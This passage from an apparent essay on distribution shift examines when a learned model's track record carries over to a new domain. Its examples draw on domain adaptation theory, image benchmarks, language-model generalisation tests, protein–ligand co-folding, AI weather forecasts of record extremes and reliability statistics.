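Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found a way to remove the model's own error from the sum. The aim is a model that disagrees with each rule in the set, on hospital B's photographs, no more often than that rule is wrong at hospital A. The set includes the joint rule, so such a model's error at B is at most λ. In practice, developers would train the model to meet a similar condition at hospital A and add an allowance for the difference between the photographs. With the figures above, the limit would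 be 11% instead of 13%. The limit still includes λ, which Stavropoulos notes people generally can't estimate without right answers from the new domain.

### Hospitals that nobody could tell apart

A better algorithm can't remove the need for information about the answers at hospital B. Zhao gives a short proof, which can be applied to the two hospitals. Suppose hospital A has no photographs of lesions under fingernails, and 30% of hospital B's photographs show them. Imagine two versions of hospital B with the same photographs. In one version every lesion under a nail is a melanoma, and in the other every one is a harmless mole. The right answers for all other photographs are the same in both.

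A learning algorithm given hospital A's diagnosed cases and hospital B's undiagnosed photographs gets the same data in both versions, so it produces the same model. That model's output for any nail lesion is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its error rates on these lesions in the two versions add up to 100%. It is therefore wrong on at least half of them in at least one version, which is at least 15% of all hospital B's patients.

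Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this proof allows for possibilities that any dermatologist would dismiss, such as every mark under a nail being a melanoma. But the dermatologist would be relying on knowledge that didn't come from the model's record.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the problem can arise even when the new photographs aren't completely unfamiliar. A small *d* and a small λ are together enough for a record to carry over, as the earlier bound implies, but covariate shift with only one of them isn't. For any learning algorithm and any number of cases, there are two domains that satisfy covariate shift and have either a small *d* or a small λ, but where the resulting model has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the new cases wrong.

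For the case where *d* is small, they describe each input by a single number. Suppose that hospitals give each lesion a colour reading from 0 to 1,000. At hospital A all the readings are odd and all the lesions are moles, while at hospital B all the readings are even and all the lesions are melanomas. Each rule in the set is a cut-off, and readings below it count as melanomas. A cut-off can hardly separate odd readings from even ones, so *d* is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs at both hospitals and so none has different answers in the two places. But a model trained at hospital A will call nearly every lesion a mole, so it will be wrong about nearly every patient at hospital B.

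Real readings wouldn't be like this, but real photographs satisfy covariate shift in much the same empty way. Two photographs almost never match in all their thousands of numbers, so a counterexample to the claim that the same photograph has the same answer at both hospitals is hard to find. The managers need to know that similar photographs have the same answer at both hospitals, which raises Goodman's question of which similarities matter.

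Having a model list several possible diagnoses instead of choosing one doesn't solve the problem by itself. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers lists that must include the right answer often enough for every class, which here means every disease. Listing every disease each time would meet this requirement, but it wouldn't help a doctor. No method can guarantee lists that are both reliable and usefully short without either right answers from the new domain or an assumption about how inputs there relate to answers.

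All these theorems are about guarantees, so they don't show that transfer usually fails. Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They want assumptions that are precise enough to support a proof and that an expert in the subject could judge true or false, and they think very few assumptions in use meet both conditions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even with very strong assumptions connecting the two domains, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. But most of these examples can come from the new domain without answers, so hospital B's undiagnosed photographs are still worth collecting.

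### Reweighting the old cases

If the mix of patients is the only thing that has changed, the managers can correct for it by reweighting hospital A's cases. The weight of a case is how common such cases are in the new domain divided by how common they were in the old one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in hospital A's record were over 70, and the model made errors on 11 of them and on 9 of the 900 younger patients. At hospital B, half the patients are over 70. Each older patient in the record then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each younger one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted number of errors is 11 × 5 + 9 × 0.56, or about 60 out of 1,000. The managers can therefore expect an error rate of about 6% at hospital B instead of 2%, even if they have no diagnoses from there.

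Hospital A's record may have another bias, because doctors confirm diagnoses only for the patients they decide to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for the change in the mix together. In tests on electronic health records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that made only one correction. They must assume that covariate shift holds and that doctors' decisions to test were as good as random among patients with the same recorded features. As they point out, nobody can test either assumption directly from the available data.

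Even if these assumptions are true, reweighting gives erratic estimates when hospital A has few cases of a kind that is common at hospital B. Suppose that only two of hospital A's 1,000 patients were over 90, but one patient in five at hospital B is. Each of those two patients gets a weight of 100, so a single mistake about one of them adds 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Kouw and Loog show that if a measurement follows a bell curve with the same centre in both domains, the weights have infinite variance when the measurement's variance in the new domain is more than twice that in the old one. If hospital A had no patients over 90, reweighting could not estimate the error rate for that group at all.

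Developers can also train a new model on cases reweighted in the same way, but this can do harm if the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* with a pair of cases like the following. Patients at hospital A have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those who score below 70 or above 90 have melanoma, and the rest have moles. The model outputs "melanoma" for every score below a single cut-off and "mole" for every score above it. The best cut-off is 70, which is wrong only about the 10% of patients who score above 90. Everyone at hospital B scores above 90, so reweighting ignores all the other cases and moves the cut-off to 100. The new model is then right about every patient at hospital B if they all have melanoma, but if they all have moles, it is wrong about every patient and the original model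 would have been right.

If the patients at hospital B have melanoma, like those with the same scores at hospital A, the old model would have been wrong about every one of them and the reweighted model is right. If they have moles, the reverse is true. The scores at hospital B are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which condition the patients have. In the second case, reweighting has raised λ from 10% to 100%. Stavropoulos cites this kind of hidden increase as a reason not to change the training distribution.

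Reweighting the training examples may have little effect on a deep network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that it changes a network early in training but that the effect fades as training continues, provided that the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this. The managers can still reweight the results of tests on a finished model, which is all they need to do to estimate its error rate.

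### Predicting well or refusing

Another approach is to let the algorithm refuse when the new domain looks too different. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that receive diagnosed cases from the old domain and undiagnosed ones from the new domain, and then either output a model or reject the new data. Such an algorithm has to meet two requirements with high probability:

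- Soundness: if it outputs a model, the model's error rate in the new domain is below a chosen limit.
- Completeness: if the inputs in both domains come from the same distribution, it outputs a model.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything. Nobody has to assume anything about the mix of inputs in the new domain.

In a simple case, patients at both hospitals have melanoma exactly when their score is above the same cut-off. Hospital A's cases show that the cut-off is somewhere between 69 and 71. The algorithm can count how many of hospital B's patients score between those numbers. If 1% do, a model with a cut-off of 70 will be wrong about at most 1% of hospital B's patients, however different they are in other ways. If 30% do, the algorithm rejects.

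For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare averages. Their algorithm checks whether each measurement has about the same average at both hospitals, then checks squares and products of measurements, up to some limit. If all the averages match, it fits a polynomial to hospital A's cases. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so when the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on hospital A's patients will also nearly agree on hospital B's.

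The error rate these methods guarantee still rises with λ when no single rule is right at both hospitals, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose hospital B had the same mix of photographs as hospital A but the opposite answer for every one. Completeness would require the algorithm to output a model, and a model that was excellent at A would be wrong about almost everyone at B. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, because λ would be 100%. So passing the test is no evidence that the relation between photographs and diagnoses has stayed the same.

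The usual guarantee is also weak when the two domains are identical. Stavropoulos points out that if the best rule is wrong 2% of the time in that case, the guarantee allows an error rate of 6%. His own criterion allows 4%, and an algorithm that meets the criterion can be used to build another whose error rate is close to 2%.

Hospital B's managers would probably rather send some patients to a dermatologist than reject the model for everyone. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no assumptions are made about the training data, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole domains can be turned into one for rejecting individual cases. An algorithm that rejects hospital B has found some difference between the patients there and those at hospital A. The new algorithm can use such differences repeatedly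 to divide patients into groups and reject the groups that are much more common at B.

Researchers already had strong reasons to think that rejecting individual cases is computationally intractable in general, even for rules that just compare a weighted sum with a cut-off. The equivalence means that rejecting whole domains is just as hard. Efficient algorithms exist for such rules when the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, but photographs of skin aren't guaranteed to. A model that rejects unfamiliar cases may also reject too many. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner, which makes it safe but useless there.

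### Reliability, local facts and optimality

The bound supports Lipton's view that a checked record is evidence, but it shows how limited that evidence is. If *d* and λ are both tiny, a low error rate at hospital A guarantees one nearly as low at hospital B. But in the example they contribute 11 of the 13 percentage points, and more checks at hospital A wouldn't reduce either of them. Checking a small sample at hospital B would help more. Suppose the managers obtained diagnoses for 150 randomly chosen patients there, and the model was wrong about three of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, they could be 95% confident that its error rate at hospital B was below about 12%, without knowing *d* or λ.

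Where nobody can get those diagnoses, the theorems support Norton's view. Any reason for thinking λ is small has to come from knowledge of the domain, such as how melanomas look and how pathologists at the two hospitals classify them. Norton can keep his slogan that all induction is local and still accept that the bound holds for any two domains, because the bound is mathematics and not an induction. People can therefore state in general terms what is enough for a record to carry over, but they need local facts to find out whether a particular record will.

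Meta-induction can't replace those facts, because the impossibility theorems apply to every learning algorithm, including one that weights other methods by their past success. In the example with scores, the cut-off of 70 has a better record at hospital A than the cut-off of 100. Managers who follow the better record will be right about every patient at hospital B or wrong about every patient, depending on something they can't observe. Schurz's theorem is consistent with this, since it assumes that people learn the right answers as they go along. Spelda and Stritecky, however, want to justify relying on a model by its optimality even in domains where nobody can check the model. The example is a more serious problem for them, because the method with the best record could be the worst one available.

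## How well the records of learned models have carried over

The theorems on domain adaptation show what can go wrong when a model moves to a new domain, but not how often it does. Researchers study that by comparing models' scores on an old domain and a new one, using known right answers for both. For language, proteins and weather, the results have varied from one pair of domains to the next, roughly as Norton's slogan that all induction is local would suggest, but for photographs they have often been surprisingly regular.

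A model that outperforms another may still do so in a new domain, even if its accuracy falls. If rankings are stable, a hospital's managers can choose between two models for diagnosing skin conditions by comparing their track records elsewhere. But to decide whether to use either one, they need to know how accurate the better model will be at their hospital.

### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on images like those they were trained on with their accuracy on images that differed from them. They tested 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection made by closely following the original procedure. A straight line relating the two rescaled accuracies explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the newer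 photographs. For satellite images taken several years after the training images, the figure was 98.4%. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, fell on the same line as deep networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line.

The rescaling expresses each accuracy as a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and one of 84.1% becomes 1. The table shows what a line through zero with a slope of 0.7 would imply.

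| Accuracy in the old domain | Rescaled | Times 0.7 | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 75.8% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.4 | 91.9% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 2.1 | 98.2% |

All three models get worse, but by predictable amounts, and their ranking stays the same. The bound from domain adaptation theory doesn't capture this, because it can make accuracy in the new domain predictable only by guaranteeing that this accuracy is close to accuracy in the old one.

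Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. Each image is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and each of the two classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud. In the new domain, the gap between the clouds is α times as large, their spread is γ times as large, and their centres have moved some distance in a random direction. For any classifier that uses a weighted sum of an image's coordinates, the rescaled accuracy in the new domain is close to α/γ times the rescaled accuracy in the old one. The random movement hardly matters because, with thousands of dimensions, its direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

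This result fails if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. A hospital's new camera can have much the same effect by accident if it changes the tint of the images and the skin model relies on tint.

Drawing the line that relates accuracy in the old domain to accuracy in the new one takes more than one model's record. Miller and colleagues drew theirs using models they had already tested on the shifted images. If hospital B knew how 50 other skin models had scored at both hospitals, it could predict a fifty-first model's score from its record at hospital A, but most of the evidence for that prediction would come from the other models' records and the correct diagnoses used to score them at hospital B. In 2022, Christina Baek and others found a partial way around this. They measured how often pairs of networks agree in each domain, which requires no correct answers in the new one,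 and found that agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy.

### Where the line bends, breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, the most worrying of them in medicine. They trained networks to find tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had not contributed to the training data. Networks that were right on 95% of the familiar slides scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new ones. Pizzochero and Ratti's network did well after a similar move between hospitals, but results from the first hospital alone could not have shown that it would.

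Small technical differences can also determine whether models' accuracy on new data follows a line when plotted against their accuracy on the original data. When the team added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. With noise that had the same statistical pattern as the photographs, it accounted for 93%. The team's mathematical model predicts a difference of this kind, but few people who want to use a model in a new domain would know which kind of shift they faced.

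When the mix of cases changes, the relation between models' accuracy on the old and new cases can be curved rather than linear. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which about 90% of the examples belonged to a majority group, and tested them on an even mix of majority and minority examples. In one dataset, cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, so a model could do well by looking at the background. Accuracy on the two groups was related by a curve, and over part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority.

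A change in the mix of cases can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical example, model P is right on 96% of majority cases and 60% of minority cases, while model Q is right on 98% and 50%. With nine majority cases for every minority case, Q has the better record, at 93.2% to P's 92.4%. On an even mix, P scores 78% and Q scores 74%. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which models for spotting malignant skin lesions did substantially worse on dark skin than on light skin. They also found that predictions based on agreement between networks are too optimistic when the training data contain misleading cues like the cats' living rooms, because the networks can make the same mistake.

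Errors in the training labels can reverse the usual positive relation between accuracy in the old domain and accuracy in the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the right answer. They corrupted labels at random, with a probability of one half. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy in the old domain tended to have lower accuracy in the new one. The relation was positive without the corrupted labels, and positive but weaker when networks stopped training before they had memorised the errors.

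To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use some detail of the image that is unrelated to the right answer. Each such detail does little harm while conditions stay the same, but a shift can change many of them at once. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data improved accuracy in the old domain but reduced it in the new one, because the extra data included more wrong labels to memorise. They used far more label noise than a careful hospital would tolerate, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. This possibility gives managers a reason to ask how the developers obtained their labels, since a success rate doesn't reveal that.

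### Rankings, scores and validity

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, is the best-studied case. When Benjamin Recht and others rebuilt its test set in 2019 by following the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order. Recht's team attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected, rather than to researchers having spent years adapting their models to the old test set. Newer models had had more opportunity to benefit from that adaptation, yet their scores fell less.

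Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use ImageNet to examine what people can conclude from a benchmark score. A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking. They take their approach from validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what an intelligence test or school exam can show. Under this approach, anyone who relies on a score must state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow, look for evidence on each condition, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak. The table applies their five types of inference to a skin model.

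| Inference | Conclusion about the skin model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will do as well on new cases from the same source | Enough test cases, drawn at random and independent of the model |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other collections of skin photographs | Performance holds up across related problems and distributions, and other ways of scoring give a similar picture |
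| Conceptualisation | It is this good at diagnosing skin disease | The problem, the cases and the scoring rule represent that task properly |
| Predictability | No model could do better | Developers have tried varied models with enough data, and the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | Doctors should act on its output in a certain way | Doing so reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

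For ImageNet, they conclude that absolute scores don't extrapolate but rankings mostly do. In one study, 16 models kept almost exactly the same order on other image tasks. In another, six well-known learning algorithms brought similar improvements on ImageNet and on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from it. Both studies concern methods more than finished models, because researchers trained the models further on the new tasks in the first and trained them from scratch in the second. The results would help a hospital that planned to train its own model more than one that wanted to buy a model and leave it unchanged, which is closer to what Recht's team tested.

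ImageNet's scoring also limits what we can conclude from its results. About a fifth of the images could reasonably have more than one label, but each has only one official answer. To allow for this, the original contest accepted any list of five guesses that included the official label. A model could therefore get full credit even if the other four guesses had nothing to do with the image.

Validity theory helps by making people state which conclusion they are drawing, but it helps less with a domain nobody has checked. The main condition for extrapolation is that performance stays similar across the relevant alternatives. That is close to the conclusion itself, and people usually establish it by testing the model on those alternatives. If hospital B can't run those tests, it has to assume the condition holds, which amounts to assuming premise 2 of the original argument.

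### Language models on unfamiliar tests

People often take a model's success on one test outside its familiar domain as a sign that it has learned the task properly and will pass other such tests. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this using natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, each on at most 128 examples from one dataset, and tested them on seven others.

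The largest OPT model, trained on a dataset called SNLI, scored 96.1% on new SNLI examples and 86.0% on MNLI, which covers a wider range of writing. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 49.7%, when guessing would give 50%. Testing it only on MNLI would have been very misleading about how well it would do on other datasets. The ranking of models also changed, with OPT scoring higher than the largest OLMo2 model on a set of science questions (76.8% to 60.7%) but lower on PAWS (49.7% to 69.6%).

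Models that are better in the familiar domain tend to be better everywhere, which could make success on one unfamiliar test appear to predict success on another. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect in three steps:

1. They tested each model repeatedly during training, on the familiar dataset and on the seven others.
2. For each unfamiliar dataset, they estimated the score one would expect from the model's familiar score at that moment, and recorded how far the real score was above or below it.
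3. They calculated whether these surpluses and shortfalls rose and fell together on different datasets.

The correlation between two datasets showed no general pattern. It could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models were no more consistent.

This is good evidence against judging a model by a single unfamiliar test. Records could still be useful for prediction, because Boglioni and colleagues set out to remove the effects of familiar skill and model size, which a buyer has no reason to ignore. In the unadjusted scores, the largest model in each family usually did best. They also studied only one task, using models that were small by current standards.

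Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) reported a much more encouraging result in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, programming and finance. Their method used a model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than seven percentage points.

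The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Krumdick and colleagues used a version with a general ability and a few more specific ones. They also chose each question in the light of the model's earlier answers, as some computerised exams do.

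The 112 tasks were new only to the model whose scores the team was predicting. In each round, 55 other models had already answered every question, and the team had used their answers to estimate how hard the questions were. The result therefore supports predicting a new model's performance only on tasks that other models have already attempted. Even on those tasks, a few predictions could have been very bad, because the seven-point error is an average.

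Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used a similar method to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 models. Across different benchmarks, their predictions ranked a question that a model would get right above one that it would get wrong 77% to 86% of the time. All of those benchmarks tested mathematics, though, so the domains were fairly similar.

### Near misses and expired failures

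Rewording a question can be enough to cause errors. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the team required them to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. If the models had failed only the same questions and their variants every time, their average would have stayed near 97%, so many of their errors must depend on the wording or on chance. A hospital that runs each photograph through a model only once, without varying the crop or brightness, would not discover such errors.

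Records of failure can go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of reasoning in small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's report of the foundation's results. A prediction in March that such models would fail at these problems for years would have been wrong by November. As Lipton's argument about old theories implies, the earlier failures were evidence about later models only if whatever caused the failures had persisted.

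The perfect score also came from a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Ratti and Zuchowski would take the result to be about the model and the set-up together, and a buyer who used the model in a different set-up could not count on the 100%.

A task is more likely to be impossible if everyone who has tried it has failed, but their failure doesn't prove that it is. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 contest in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for whether a family would suffer material hardship and 0.03 for whether someone would be laid off. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable. To conclude that they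 are, researchers would have to rule out that a larger survey, or one with different questions, would have allowed better predictions.

### Drug molecules unlike the training set

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know where a small molecule, or ligand, will sit on a protein and at what angle, which is called its pose. Conventional docking programs start from the protein's known shape and search for the pose that scores best on a formula for the forces involved. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, learn from known structures and predict the shapes of the protein and ligand together. AlphaFold 2's excellent record was for predicting the shapes of proteins on their own.

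Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four co-folding methods on 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the methods' training cutoff. A newly released structure may still be nearly identical to one in the training data. When the team accounted for this similarity, they concluded that the methods largely memorise poses, which makes them much less useful for designing new drugs.

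Some comparisons with older methods don't use a cut-off date to keep training data out of the test set. In *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success*, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 were among the best performers at fitting ligands to protein structures determined with a different ligand. But AlphaFold 3's training data included 19 of the 22 test structures for one enzyme and 56 of the 69 for another, which may account for part of its lead.

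*MIRAGE* (2026) compared Boltz-2's success on protein families well represented in its training data with its success on families that were rare or missing. Given only the protein's own sequence, the model succeeded on 66% of familiar cases and 2% of unfamiliar ones. The researchers then added an alignment, a list of related sequences from other organisms that shows which parts of the protein have changed together during evolution. Success on unfamiliar families rose to 46%, and success on familiar ones stayed at 66%.

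The model was the same in both runs. Whether its record carried over depended largely on the information its users supplied. Tests on familiar proteins did not show this, because the alignment made no difference there. A laboratory that ran only those tests might reasonably have left the alignment out to save time.

*MIRAGE* also examined predictions of how strongly a ligand binds. On unfamiliar families, a random forest, a much simpler learned method that had seen no examples from those families, did better than both co-folding models tested. The docking program smina did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar families, so its record carried over. But a stable record is useful only if the performance is good enough, and smina did badly overall, with a correlation of only 0.095 between its scores and the measured strengths.

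Co-folding can also succeed with unfamiliar ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared three co-folding models with the physics-based program DOCK3.7 on ligands for Mac1, a coronavirus enzyme. Many of the ligands were unlike those in the training data. In 489 structures, the co-folding models put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 80% for DOCK3.7, even though DOCK3.7 was given the enzyme's real shape. This is a fairly loose standard, since a ligand can be in the right place but face the wrong way. All of the structures also involved the same enzyme, so the study doesn't show whether the models can handle new proteins.

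These results conflict less than they seem to, because a case can be unfamiliar in different ways. A review, *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows*, likewise concludes that co-folding beats conventional docking in favourable cases but that its success depends heavily on similarity to the training data. Chemists working with an unfamiliar protein therefore need a way to tell which predictions to trust. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes checking whether predicted structures agree with one another. This check is worth doing, but models trained on the same database may also agree on a wrong pose that they have all memorised.

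### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasts get an independent check within days, and AI models such as GraphCast have an excellent track record on ordinary weather. Extremes are a harder test because a record-breaking temperature has never been measured at that place before. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the European forecasting centre's high-resolution model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate records, and according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it.

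Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, attributes the result to neural networks' difficulty in going beyond the range of their training data, whereas the laws of physics still hold in conditions nobody has seen. He concludes that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable" (quoted in KIT, 2026). Norton would probably like this explanation, since it identifies a fact that justifies the step from ordinary weather to extreme weather. But two later studies cast doubt on whether the neural networks failed in the first place.

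*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on records broken in 2022. Its authors include the lead author of the earlier study. The table converts the results for heat into numbers of cases for every 100 times a record was broken.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
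| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had measured errors only when a record was actually broken, so false alarms didn't count, and a forecaster who predicted a record every day would have scored very well. Under a different score that also penalises false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models on longer-range forecasts.

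Which model is better therefore depends on how much worse a missed record is than a false alarm. If a missed record counts twice as much, Aurora has the lowest weighted error total in the table. If it counts four times as much, HRES does. A health service preparing for heatwaves might well choose HRES, while a power company that pays heavily for every false alarm might choose Aurora.

The AI models rarely predict extremes, partly because of how they are trained. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 30°C, the best forecast by this standard is 33°C, even if the model has detected the risk of 40°C. HRES instead calculates one way the weather could develop, which may well be the extreme one. To compare how much information the forecasts contain regardless of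 this difference, researchers can recalibrate each model by replacing its forecast with the range of outcomes that followed similar forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES for every weather variable and type of record tested. Biegert and colleagues found more mixed results, with the models containing roughly similar amounts of information.

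Some newer AI models avoid the problem by producing many possible forecasts instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with an ensemble of 50 forecasts from the European centre's physics-based model. It, too, studies heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% that were higher than all of WeatherNext2's forecasts and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

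A simple statistical correction, based on the physics model's errors in 2018 and 2019, reduced that model's figure to between 9% and 16%. This is a good use of a track record, because people can correct a forecaster whose past errors follow a stable pattern. The AI models still gave better probabilities. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score was 24% better than the uncorrected physics model's, and the corrected model's was 14% better.

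Measurements don't cover every point on Earth, so researchers usually score forecasts against an analysis, a global estimate that combines observations with a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues compared two widely used analyses. One contained 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Developers had adjusted the two AI models to data like the first analysis, and the models' advantage on records became inconsistent when they were scored against the second. The team therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which the AI models had not directly trained. WeatherNext2 again did better on records, by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. The size of its advantage depends on which data are used to score the forecasts.

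The two sides may eventually agree. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models as well, though outsiders can't check some of the newest models because they aren't public.

A temperature that sets a record in one place may still be within the range of a model's training data. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than on any July day in the 1979–2017 data that Wessel and colleagues used for comparison, but many other places have had hotter days. A model that has learned how heat builds up over Spain may be able to apply that to England. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, describes this kind of learning from other regions. If that explains the success in 2022, the success is weaker evidence that models can forecast heat beyond anything yet seen anywhere. Wessel and colleagues don't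 rule out that their models would fail to forecast such heat. They also leave open how well AI models would forecast tropical cyclones and extreme rain, which are too rare for one year's data to settle the question.

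## How much a record counts when conditions change

Even if a weather model forecasts a million ordinary days correctly, we may not learn how well it will forecast a day hotter than any on record. Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades because they often need failure rates so low that a track record can hardly establish them, even when conditions stay the same.

### Failure-free records in an unchanged setting

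Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a steady rate of *p* per mile. The probability of driving *N* miles without one is then e^(−*pN*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, we need enough miles without a fatal crash that such a record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at rate *p*. This takes about 3/*p* miles, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human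 one, showing that they are safer at all would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe enough before people start using them.

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses aircraft controls that should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also show that if we know little about a system except that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for that long again without failing is only about half. They doubt that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could make up for so large a shortfall.

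All these figures assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which they rarely do. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, argues that the calculations are still useful for exposing exaggerated claims. A record too short to support a claim under that assumption will not support it when the system or its surroundings change.

### A worked example

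The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that after an unbroken run of *n* successes, the chance that the next case is a failure is 1/(*n* + 2). His rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they share one failure rate, and that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start.

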